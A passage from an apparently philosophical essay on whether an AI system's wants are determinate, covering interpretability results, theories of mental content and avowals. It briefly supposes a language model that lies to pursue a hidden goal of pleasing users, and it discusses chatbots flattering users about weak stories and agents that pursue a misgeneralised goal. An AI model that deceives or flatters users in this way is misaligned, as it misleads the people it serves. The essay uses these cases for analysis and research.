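Harder training did not reliably reduce the number of explanations. Networks trained to compute several functions at once did have fewer, but the decline stopped at about four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier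 layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

These totals overstate the problem, because many of the explanations don't conflict. For example, two circuits can each be enough to compute XOR. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had valid mappings. Two of those four use the same pair of neurons with the labels "true" and "false" swapped, like the "neither" account above.

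In one circuit that the paper lists in full, the same neuron counts as a "not both" gate in half of the interpretations and as a "neither" gate in the other half. Its activation is at one level when both inputs are off, at another when both are on, and in between when only one is on. Whether it computes "not both" or "neither" depends on where we draw the line between high and low activation. Both descriptions are true of the neuron, just as one thermometer reading can show that water is above freezing and below boiling. The interpretations conflict only if they include the claim that later neurons use one of these facts and ignore the other. An experimenter could test that claim by setting the neuron to its middle level.

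Méloux and colleagues don't sort their explanations into harmless and conflicting ones, so we can't tell how many actually conflict. They report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. They also ask why anyone should dismiss a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

### Maps that do the computing

In large networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to many variables. Researchers therefore let the alignment map mix the activations of a layer's neurons before assigning the results to variables. The map has to be reversible so that experimenters can translate activations into the algorithm's variables, replace the value of one variable, and translate the result back. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map may be.

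Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs, as one could list all strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
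- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

The proof works because the activations in each layer identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute from them the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, it can translate the result into activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map does the computing, so the network only has to store the input and output the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner fits every reward function for a similar reason, since it already contains the whole policy.

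In the XOR network above, neuron 1 responds the same way to A alone and B alone. The hidden activations don't distinguish the two cases, so no map can recover "A without B" from them. But suppose neuron 1's activation is 1 for A alone and 0.9 for B alone, and both count as "on" for the output neuron. An unrestricted map can use this difference, although the network doesn't. Some swaps make "A without B" and "B without A" true together, a combination that no input produces. The map can translate this combination into any activations that make the output neuron fire. With such a map, the rival algorithm that matched the network on 10 of 16 pairs would match it on all 16.

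The last assumption in Sutter and colleagues' theorem limits it to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. Their summary, that any network can match any algorithm, is therefore too broad. The theorem does not show, for example, that an XOR network can match a chess program.

Their experiments also covered networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible, non-linear map, the interchange accuracy was 100% on untrained models with random weights. On another task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched,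 the interchange accuracy was over 80% for a small network with random weights.

A perfect map may exist without anyone being able to find it. One algorithm for the equality task copied the first object and did everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% even with the non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. In another experiment, a map learned from sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. An auditor who requires a map to work on new inputs as well will reject some of the spurious matches, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that she will reject them all.

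### Restricting the maps

The maps are usually restricted to *linear* ones, which can rotate the space of activations but cannot bend it. The linear maps in these experiments also preserve distances, so A alone and B alone would stay 0.1 apart in the altered XOR network. If the base has both inputs on, then according to the rival algorithm, copying "A without B" from a donor with A alone should turn the output on, while copying it from a donor with B alone should leave the output off. But the activations after these two swaps would differ by at most 0.1, and the output neuron would have to switch within that gap. These maps can't turn a small difference that has no effect on the network's output into one that controls it.

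The results on Pythia suggest that linear maps reflect something real about the model. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to get the giving task right after about 3,000 steps of training. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% both before and after that point. The linear map's score rose as the model improved and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this conclusion appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do part of the task itself.

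The restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. Researchers have found apparent exceptions, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map could miss a variable that a network uses but stores in a more complicated way. But allowing more flexible maps makes a match less informative, and no principle determines how flexible they should be. Deciding which maps count as simple is another choice of description language.

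Even strict maps leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues assigned gates directly to neurons, without rotating anything, and still found many mappings.

### Putnam's rock

Philosophers had a similar dispute about ordinary objects. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A rock's exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats, so one can list its states over ten minutes and pair them in order with the states the automaton goes through. If a rock computes everything in this sense, it means little to say that a brain or a network computes something.

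Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's pairing covers only what the rock happened to do. An object implements a computation only if it would also have moved to the right states from other starting points and with other inputs. Chalmers found that this still made some simple automata too easy to implement, so he added that when a state of the computation has several parts, each part has to correspond to a separate part of the object.

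Interchange interventions test Chalmers's first condition directly, because they show what a network would do if one of its states were different. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem meet that condition. The condition about structure doesn't rule them out, because they can mix all the neurons in a layer, and the resulting quantities are then treated as separate parts. The theorem would no longer apply if each variable had to have its own neurons, but researchers gave up that requirement because real networks seem to spread variables over many neurons.

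In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as a basis for explaining what systems compute. The theorem doesn't refute such a defence, but it means the defence must restrict which maps count. Requiring maps to generalise is a promising restriction. A map that works only for the names in its training set may have memorised them, but one that also predicts the effects of interventions on new names has captured something about the network.

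Chalmers also had less to prove than an auditor does, because he could answer Putnam by showing that a rock fails to implement some computations. An auditor who wants to know which algorithm a network uses has to rule out every rival, and the XOR counts show that many rivals can remain even with separate neurons and interventions.

### What interventions can certify

*Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a more encouraging result about when a finite number of experiments can establish a claim about a network's mechanism. The answer depends on D*, the *information distance*. Among all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, one is the hardest to tell apart from the actual mechanism. D* is the average amount of information each experiment gives against that mechanism when the experimenter divides her trials in the best way.

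If D* is zero, no number of trials will establish the claim. If it is positive, and the experimenter accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim, then

average number of trials needed ≥ log(1/α) ÷ D*

For example, suppose an experimenter tests the claim that a certain pair of components carries the answer to a question more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 96.3%. D* is then 0.963 ln(0.963/0.9) + 0.037 ln(0.037/0.1), or about 0.028. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so the experimenter needs at least 106 trials on average. In a model with this success rate, He and colleagues needed a median of 528. In a similar model with a rate of 90.7%, they needed 43,756, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold.

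D* also depends on what the experimenter can observe. The preprint describes two small systems that give the same outputs at a set delay after each input. One feeds signals back into itself, while the other passes them along a chain. Integrated information, a measure of how much a system loses when cut into parts, is 0.28 bits for the system with feedback and zero for the chain. If an experimenter sees only inputs and outputs at that delay, D* is zero and she can never tell which system she has. If she can also record one interior unit, about 17 trials give her odds of 20 to 1.

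The researchers then applied this method to *attention heads*, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied the outputs of a few heads at the last word of one prompt, the donor, into another prompt and checked whether the model now ranked the donor's answer above the original one. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needed three heads to switch the answer more than 90% of the time on the giving task. Five models with the same architecture, which differed only in their random starting point, each needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. In 30 small recurrent networks with perfect accuracy on another task, the number of hidden units needed ranged from two to four.

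The main test covered seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before running it, the researchers registered their claims and predicted how many interventions each would need for certification. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The other three claims aren't necessarily false, since a test can end without enough evidence.

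Each of the 223 claims had the form "some set of at most k heads is enough, at this threshold". One successful set establishes such a claim, even if many other sets also work, so the result is compatible with the many circuits Méloux and colleagues found. The certificate doesn't show whether the set is the only one, which algorithm it carries out or what its heads represent.

He and colleagues came closer to uniqueness in some cases. They certified 118 claims that no single head, or no pair of heads, was enough, and this fixed the minimum number of heads exactly for six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In each of the six GPT-2 models, the smallest sufficient set was unique among the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. This uniqueness depends on the researchers' choices to count whole heads, look only at the last word and set the threshold at 90%. At 95%, GPT-2 small would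 need four heads instead of three.

### Which disagreements make a goal indeterminate

"Several explanations" can mean a different explanation for each of several networks that behave alike. The GPT-2 models solve the giving task with different numbers of heads, but this doesn't make anything about a single model indeterminate, because researchers can find out how many heads each model needs by intervening on it. If two agents behaved identically in every situation through different mechanisms, an interpretationist who considers only behaviour would attribute the same wants to both, while a representational realist might attribute different ones. They would disagree about what wanting is, but neither would have to say that either agent's wants are indeterminate.

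A single network can have several true descriptions. "Neither or both" and "one but not both" describe the same XOR mechanism, and two overlapping circuits may each be enough to produce the behaviour. Such descriptions don't conflict, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit don't, and an auditor can use whichever is convenient. Descriptions that ascribe different goals do conflict, and only those could make a goal indeterminate.

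Indeterminacy can arise here only when descriptions of a single network contradict each other. If an intervention would favour one of them, the auditor should carry it out. A tie is indeterminacy only if it survives every intervention and every restriction on maps that we have good reason to accept. Unrestricted maps would produce ties everywhere, but they do so by adding computations that the network doesn't perform, which is a reason to reject such maps rather than to conclude that networks have no definite mechanisms. Cases are harder when two reasonable restrictions favour different descriptions.

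Most disagreements about mechanism are also irrelevant to goals. Two accounts of the corridor agent could locate the same computation in different neurons and still agree on what it pursues. But suppose researchers find a component in the agent's network that holds the number 10, and when they change the number to 3, the agent walks to cell 3 and stops. This would be strong evidence that the agent has a target and doesn't just step right out of habit, which its ordinary behaviour could never have shown.

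But one observer can say that the agent wants to reach the end of the corridor and that the component stores that location. The third observer can say that the agent wants the coin and that the component stores the agent's mistaken belief about where the coin is. Both accounts predict the same result for every number the researchers put into the component. An alignment map pairs the component's activations with cell numbers, but it doesn't determine whether a number stands for the location of the end or of the coin.

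## From an internal mechanism to the content of a want

Suppose researchers knew the corridor agent's algorithm for certain, including the component whose number determines where the agent stops. Suppose also that the training corridors varied in length from eight to twelve cells, that the coin was always in the last cell, and that the number always matched that cell.

They would still have to establish whether the component's state is a desire or a belief, and what it is about. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The thermostat updates its reading to match the room and uses its setting to control the heating. The agent's number is partly like the reading and partly like the setting, since it changes with the length of the corridor and also directs the agent's steps.

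### What the state correlates with

Information theories identify a state's content by what the state correlates with. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Whenever the component held 9 in training, the coin was in cell 9 and the corridor ended at cell 9, so the state carried both pieces of information.

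If the coin is later somewhere else, the number still correlates with the end. A theory that counts only current correlations therefore implies that the number is about the end. But such a theory would also make the third observer's claim that the agent is permanently wrong about the coin false by definition. Dretske instead counted the information a state carried when the learning period ended. This allows for later mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether the number is about the coin or the end.

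Jerry Fodor's theory can settle whether the number is about the coin or the end. A painted mule may make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do. Researchers could test for a similar dependence by hiding the wall and the coin in turn. If the number stops matching the coin's position when they hide the wall, but still matches the wall's position when they hide the coin, then its link to the coin depends on its link to the wall, so on Fodor's theory it is about the end.

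That still wouldn't show what the agent wants. People often want things that are nowhere near them, so a desire for coins needn't correlate with coins. Information theories work best for perception, as Chalmers notes, and they are more useful for identifying an agent's beliefs than its desires.

### What the state brings about

According to use theories, what a state represents depends on its effects. If amplifying some activity in a network makes the network seek out cats, that is evidence that the activity represents cats. By this standard, the agent's number represents a destination, because changing the number changes where the agent goes.

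But reaching the last cell also puts the agent next to the wall and, in training, gets it the coin and ends the run. Researchers can separate some of these effects by moving the coin. Moving the coin can't rule out the third observer's account, because use theories, like Stalnaker's definition, evaluate an agent's actions relative to its beliefs.

A related theory holds that an internal state can represent something by sharing its structure. In rats, the connections between certain brain cells mirror the distances between places, and rats may use this internal map to plan routes. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) warns that such matches are easy to find. The numbers 1 to 12 mirror the order of the cells in a corridor, but also the months of the year. Williams argues that a match gives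 a state content only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at a task. For the corridor agent, we would have to know whether success means getting the coin or reaching the end.

### What training selected

*Teleosemantics* uses history to define success. The heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping it, and on this view mental states get their content from functions of this kind. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's complaint that functions don't settle a state's content. If nearly all the small, dark, moving things around the toads' ancestors were flies, selection for catching flies was also selection for catching small, dark, moving things.

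The coin and the end coincided in training in the same way. But we know that the reward rule rewarded the agent for touching the coin. Reaching the last cell of a corridor with no coin would have brought no reward. This is a good reason to say that training selected the agent for getting coins. It also implies that an agent that runs past every coin for the rest of its existence still wants coins and is very bad at getting them.

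We can also describe what training selected in other ways. The number took the agent to the last cell, where it touched the coin. This produced a reward, which led the training algorithm to strengthen the connections responsible. Each of these effects helps explain why the component survived training. We say the heart's function is to pump blood, rather than to produce grandchildren, because pumping is its own contribution. By that standard, the component's function is to get the agent to the last cell. Its function is to get the coin if we go by what the reward depended on, and to obtain reward if we go by what directly drove the training algorithm.

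In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal one of their field's dogmas. A forum post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares one kind of reinforcement learner to an agent with desires and "a little demon that manipulates the desires". On this picture, reward changes what the agent wants without being what it wants. De Font Reaulx objects that defining reward instead as whatever satisfies the goals an agent has acquired leads to a regress, because learning a new goal requires a target, which is what goals were supposed to provide.

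The designers' intention is no more reliable. Langosco and colleagues were studying how agents come to pursue the wrong goal, so they may well have hoped that their agent would ignore the coin. It would be odd if that hope helped determine what the agent wanted.

A state's history also can't fully replace its use in determining its content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that selection gives a state content only if the system already uses that state in an organised way.

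### Which kinds of training produce goals

Goldstein and Levinstein think that training language models is enough like natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. They consider this difference irrelevant, because both processes preserve what works and so provide a standard of normal functioning.

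Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only some kinds of training produce goals. He starts from Dretske's account of action. On this account, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets counts as acting because an internal state that correlates with red pellets has come to cause pecking, partly due to that correlation. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, doesn't seem to pursue anything, but it meets the same conditions, since a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas comes to cause the label "panda".

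Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet learned the right answer to each picture separately, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what it encounters later, and it can learn to take an action for the sake of what follows. Consider the three-cell corridor again, with a reward of 1 for entering cell 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step towards

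reward received + 0.9 × the best estimate available in the next cell

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the agent adopts each new value in full. On its first run, the estimate for stepping right from cell 2 rises to 1. On its second, the estimate for stepping right from cell 1 rises to 0.9, although that step has never earned a reward itself. The agent now has a reason to take the step because of where it leads. Butlin thinks this kind of learning is what makes a system an agent.

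Suppose engineers train a second network to copy the first network's moves from examples. It may end up with the same policy, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training did not depend on what the moves led to. He also accepts that if a perfect replica of a person formed by chance in a swamp, it would not be an agent at first. Interpretationists would reject both conclusions, since the copies behave like the originals.

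By Butlin's standard, a language model trained only to predict text isn't an agent, because its predictions in training don't affect what it reads next. A model trained by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks with tools would probably qualify. But reinforcement learning could produce an agent that wants the coin or one that wants the end, so Butlin's test for having goals doesn't identify which goal an agent has.

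Some agents seem to make this easier by storing their expectations explicitly. Butlin describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps a table of the reward it expects in each state and searches ahead for the best sequence of actions. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that search ahead can, in a sense, act for reasons. One could look up the reward such an agent expects at the end of a corridor with no coin. But if the agent had always found a coin there, no experience would support that entry, and the number might only reflect the default value the programmer chose.

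### Representations and dispositions in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from the main theories of representation. They claim that the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection.

Their main example is the Othello network, which learned from lists of moves without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes identified what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe could have computed the board from a record of the moves, even if the network never did. The researchers therefore edited the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board.

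Some of the other evidence is weaker. Models trained only on text arrange colour words by similarity somewhat as people arrange colours. Williams would ask whether these models represent colours or only the way people write about them.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about desires, which require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They find some evidence for such dispositions in coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. But these agents take their goals from a user's prompt and often start each session with no memory of the last. More seriously, a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour.

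One reply Goldstein and Levinstein consider is that each session creates a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. The second reply needs independent support, because a hidden goal and suitable lies could explain almost any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They expect that those who think desires are internal representations will find it easier to settle, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models.

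### What probes leave open

Friedman and Duede doubt that this access will be enough. To find out whether a model represents truth, researchers train a probe on the model's activity as it processes sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labelled false. The labels would be almost the same if the sentences were sorted by whether experts widely believe them or whether they are reasonable, so a probe that predicts the labels well may have detected any of these properties. One early truth probe was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth.

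Friedman and Duede add that the state might not be a belief even if it tracks truth. It could be an *acceptance*, which means treating something as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A climber may believe that an old rope is sound but refuse to accept this when her life depends on it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell which one a model has, researchers would have to change the stakes without changing the evidence. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this test.

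They say less about desire. They discuss features that a desire typically has, such as making a system act to bring something about and drawing its attention to relevant information. They suspect that observing a model's choices in different environments would be an important way to test for these features, but they don't show that internal methods would fail.

They recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, and studying what it does. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then let the models choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read or argued about such issues, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

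This only partly returns us to behavioural interpretation. Nearby properties such as "widely believed by experts" create underdetermination, which researchers could reduce by adding true sentences that most experts reject, if they knew enough to label them. Behaviour in more contexts would help distinguish belief from acceptance, but it can't rule out the third observer's account of the corridor agent. Friedman and Duede can tolerate such ties because they mainly want to predict and steer models, and they propose largely setting aside whether models have mental states.

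### Using the theories together

Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough for a complete theory of content, and says that theories increasingly combine them. A realist can argue that several incomplete theories together rule out most of the alternatives. In the corridor, researchers could use information to find out what the agent represents, and then use its actions to work out what it wants. Suppose they move the coin to cell 1 and the agent still walks right. They might find any of the following inside the network:

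| What happens inside the network | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No state changes with the coin's position | The agent has no beliefs about where the coin is and wants the end |
| A state tracks the coin, but editing it never affects the agent's route | The agent detects the coin but doesn't want it |
| The number starts as the coin's cell, and a later step overwrites it with the last cell | The agent wants the coin, but a fault gives it a false belief about where the coin is |

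The agent behaves identically in all three cases, but only the last supports the third observer's account. For a realist, then, the behavioral evidence only underdetermined the choice between that account and its rival, and evidence from inside the network could settle it.

The theories can also conflict. In the first case, the theories based on information and use favour the end, while the one based on history favours the coin if we go by what the reward depended on. There is no agreed rule for weighing the theories against each other, so this resembles the indeterminacy of compromise that Lewis accepted. The choice makes little difference to an engineer who only needs predictions, though it could matter for the agent's wellbeing.

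Language models are harder cases. A chatbot that praises a weak story may represent both what would please the user and what a rater would approve of, and both may affect its answer. If researchers edited each representation and both edits changed the answer, they would have found two influences on the chatbot's behaviour. They would still need to find out whether it wants both things or wants one only as a means to the other, and its training may never have given it a reason to treat the two differently.

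## When saying what one wants could make it so

Researchers could also ask the chatbot which of the two things it wants. An *avowal* is a speaker's first-person statement of what it wants, such as "I want your story to be good". The chatbot's avowal might be evidence of what it wants if it already has a definite want, but otherwise it has nothing to report. Some philosophers, however, think that saying what one wants can help to make it true that one wants it, much as making a promise creates an obligation. Such a *constitutive avowal* could give a speaker a definite want where its earlier behaviour fitted several.

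Suppose Nadia has gone running with her friend Tom every Saturday for a year. The runs gave her both exercise and his company, so her behaviour fits wanting either. Then Tom injures his knee and asks what she wants to do on Saturdays. She has never thought about it, and nothing in her habits or her head favours one answer. She thinks it over and says, "I want to spend the time with you." After that she brings coffee to his flat each week. One Saturday she goes running instead, and when Tom complains, she apologises and comes the next week. It is now natural to say that she wants his company, and her answer seems to have helped make this true.

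### Detection and expression

On detection accounts, a speaker observes or works out a state that is already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes several versions. *Inner sense* accounts propose a mechanism that takes a person's mental states as input and produces beliefs about them, somewhat as perception does for objects. On *self-interpretation* accounts, people infer their wants from evidence. In an example from the philosopher Krista Lawlor, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her mind. She doesn't know whether this is a real longing or a daydream. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

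Katherine may be right, but before Tom asked his question, Nadia had no want of this kind to find. If an inner mechanism had led her to believe then that she wanted his company, the belief would have been false.

According to expressive accounts, an avowal voices a state directly. For Dorit Bar-On, "I'm so happy!" is like a smile, because it comes from the feeling without an intermediate judgement that the speaker is happy. This explains why it would be odd to ask the speaker for evidence. But a want has to exist before anyone can voice it, so expression can't settle what Nadia wants either. The account also gives an auditor little help with a chatbot, which could have picked up the words "I want to help you" from human writing without having the want.

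Some philosophers hold both that stating an attitude is a way of expressing oneself and that the speaker can determine what the attitude is. *Expressing First-Person Authority* argues that someone who states an attitude normally expresses her authority to determine what that attitude will be.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's constitutive account builds on an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world affairs rather than search your mind for a belief. Likewise, Nadia can answer Tom by thinking about what would be worth doing on Saturdays. In Moran's central cases, the conclusion she reaches is her attitude, and she doesn't have to do anything further to acquire it.

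In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer discusses Moran's example of a woman who observes her own mind with perfect accuracy, as a telepath might, but can't affect what happens in it. Moran thinks something has gone badly wrong with her, because her wants don't respond to her reasons. If he is right, a person's authority over her own mind must involve more than accurate self-observation.

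McGeer agrees with this but thinks deliberation often isn't enough. A desire is a complex set of dispositions to think, feel and act, and Nadia could conclude that she should want Tom's company without acquiring them. McGeer gives the example of a trainee pilot who knows she should trust her instruments over her bodily sense of direction. Under stress she may fail to do so, and a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot can help. Moran would say that a person who needs such help to maintain an attitude is alienated from it, but McGeer thinks the attitude is still the person's own, because she is regulating herself to fit her own judgment.

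On McGeer's account, when Nadia tells Tom "I want to spend the time with you", she makes a commitment that he may hold her to, and she makes her statement true partly by living up to it. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares this to chess. When an opponent breaks a rule, a player doesn't look for other rules that would explain the move. He assumes that one of them has made a mistake and needs correcting. Similarly, when Nadia goes running instead, Tom can complain without revising his view of what she wants. Nadia has to change what she does to repair the mismatch between her words and her actions, and observing herself more carefully would not help.

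An interpretationist can accept all this without adding a new kind of fact about wants. Nadia's answer changes how she behaves afterwards, and her new behaviour fits one ascription better than the other. The account also suits theories that identify desires with dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some of these theories include dispositions to have other thoughts and feelings, as well as to act. On those theories, Nadia's avowal would have to change some of her other thoughts and feelings as well as where she goes on Saturdays.

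### Wright on intention

Crispin Wright's constitutive account is about intentions. Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, sets out its central claim. Under suitable conditions,

S intends to do something if and only if S judges that she intends to do it.

The conditions are that S has the necessary concepts, is attending to the question and isn't deceiving herself. Someone who favours detection could accept the claim and explain it by saying that people are excellent observers of their own intentions. Wright thinks S's judgements determine what she intends, provided that four requirements hold:

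- We can know the claim just by reflecting on the concept of intention.
- The conditions don't amount to "whatever it takes for S to be right", which would make the claim trivial.
- The conditions don't presuppose what S intends.
- The best explanation of all this is that her judgements fix the facts.

Self-deception causes trouble for the second requirement, because ruling it out comes close to ruling out every way of being wrong. Wright solves this by presuming that a speaker isn't deceiving herself, so her judgement settles what she intends unless there is evidence of self-deception.

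Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, allows that others may reject an avowal of an attitude if rejecting it would make better sense of the speaker's behaviour. But he thinks we can't distrust everything a person says about her hopes, beliefs and intentions and still regard her as having attitudes. We presume that people's avowals are true because we already take people to have minds. An auditor is trying to find out, among other things, whether a chatbot has attitudes, so she can't start from the same presumption.

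Wright also distinguishes avowals from conclusions that people draw about themselves. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine learns that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley, is surprised by how much this upsets her, and concludes that she loves him herself. One could ask Emma for her evidence, and in real life such a conclusion might be mistaken. Similarly, a chatbot that reread its answers and concluded that it wants to please people would have no more authority on the matter than anyone else who read them.

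### What a language model would have to do

Nadia's answer could settle what she wanted because she meant it, acted on it afterwards, treated the missed Saturday as a lapse to put right, and was around long enough for Tom to hold her to it. It is harder to say what in a language model would meet these conditions.

**Sincerity.** Nadia's words matched her judgement. A model's statement would have to come from something that works like a judgement about what to pursue, but "I want to be helpful" may only be a phrase that its training rewarded. Moran's account suggests looking at how the model responds to reasons. Suppose a chatbot says that it wants to get a user's story published, and the user explains that she only plans to read it to her grandchildren. If the chatbot's statement came from weighing reasons, its stated aim and its advice should both change in response.

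*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, so they can't understand minds, and so they can't perform speech acts. If that is right, no language model can avow anything. The claim about causation is the weakest part of the argument, since coding agents often find out why a program fails and fix it. A defender could reply that the agents only reproduce repairs from their training data, but that would be hard to maintain for unfamiliar programs.

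A chatbot's statements stay in the text it reads for the rest of the conversation, so they can affect every later answer. Researchers could change "I want to be honest about your story" to "I want to encourage you", keep everything else the same and see whether the later advice changes. If it does, the model might only be continuing the text in a likely way, because characters who say they want to be honest usually go on to be honest. That possibility needn't trouble McGeer, who thinks much of people's self-regulation is automatic. It is a bigger problem for Moran, because the chatbot's advice would depend on its earlier words rather than on any reasons for being honest.

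Suppose a chatbot says it wants to be honest and then calls a weak story lovely. When the user points this out, the chatbot apologises and gives a blunt assessment. It seems to be doing what Nadia did, but a chatbot trained to agree with people may apologise whatever the accusation. One could check by accusing it of flattery after a blunt assessment. If it is holding itself to its statement that it wants to be honest, it should reject the accusation.

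*AI assertion* argues that an entity can make assertions only if those it interacts with can sanction it and its outputs have the function of describing things. It concludes that models trained only on their initial text fail the second requirement. For a finished chatbot, the obvious sanction is more training. But then the developers correct the lapse, whereas Nadia corrected herself. Upbringing also shapes people from outside, so what matters is whether the chatbot can notice and correct its own lapses after training.

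**Persistence.** Tom can remind Nadia next week of what she said. If a chatbot starts each conversation with no record of the last, a user can't hold it to what it said yesterday. Saved notes would help only if the system treated an old avowal as its own commitment and not as one more document to read.

It is also unclear who is making the avowal. The same weights might produce "I want to be honest with you" after one prompt and "I just want you to enjoy writing" after another. Wright points out that someone who avows indifference to a coming election can't be mistaken about whose indifference it is. But a listener can't infer from this what "I" refers to when a chatbot uses it. The two statements may conflict if both are about the underlying model, but not if each is about the virtual entity that Chalmers ties to a single conversation.

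Constitutive accounts support attributing the want to the conversation rather than to the underlying model. A chatbot's statement can guide the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't give a new want to the model or to any other conversation. If a model avows the same want in every conversation and always acts on it, its training probably produced both the avowals and the behaviour. The avowals may then be true, but they would report or express a want that was already there.

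### Does the avowal need interpreting?

An avowal consists of words, and someone has to interpret them. Davidson's speaker, who calls emeralds "blue," can't show which stone she wanted by adding, "I really do want the blue one." If she needs another avowal to explain this one, that avowal will need explaining too, and so on without end.

Wright's account faces a similar regress, because a judgement about one's intention is itself an attitude with a content. If a second judgement fixes that content, we can ask what fixes the content of the second. If interpretation fixes the content of the first judgement, the indeterminacy that the avowal was supposed to remove may return. Wright also relies on other people's interpretation of the speaker's words and actions to show when she is deceiving herself. Khani argues that Wright doesn't need to, because widespread self-deception would already violate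 the requirements that the speaker be rational and have the right concepts, and isolated cases are failures that the account was never meant to cover. Even if Khani is right, that doesn't settle what fixes the content of the judgement.

McGeer has a better answer to the regress, because on her account an avowal works by changing what the speaker does. Nadia's answer makes company a better interpretation of what she wants than exercise, because she now visits Tom even when there is no chance to run. Quine might still say that her "you" could refer to undetached parts of Tom, and her answer does not rule this out.

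An avowal can break a tie in this way only if the two wants would lead to different conduct. Suppose the corridor agent could talk and said, "I want the coin." If it kept walking to the last cell even after we showed it the coin in cell 1, one observer could say that by "coin" it means the end of the corridor. The third observer could still say that it wants the coin but can't give up its false belief. If it turned round and fetched the coin, that would count against both accounts, but its conduct would have settled the matter rather than its avowal.

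### False avowals and new wants

The conditions allow for people to lie about their wants or be wrong about them, which would be impossible if saying that one wants something always made it true. If Nadia had answered as she did out of kindness, then gone running alone every Saturday without regret, her avowal would have been false.

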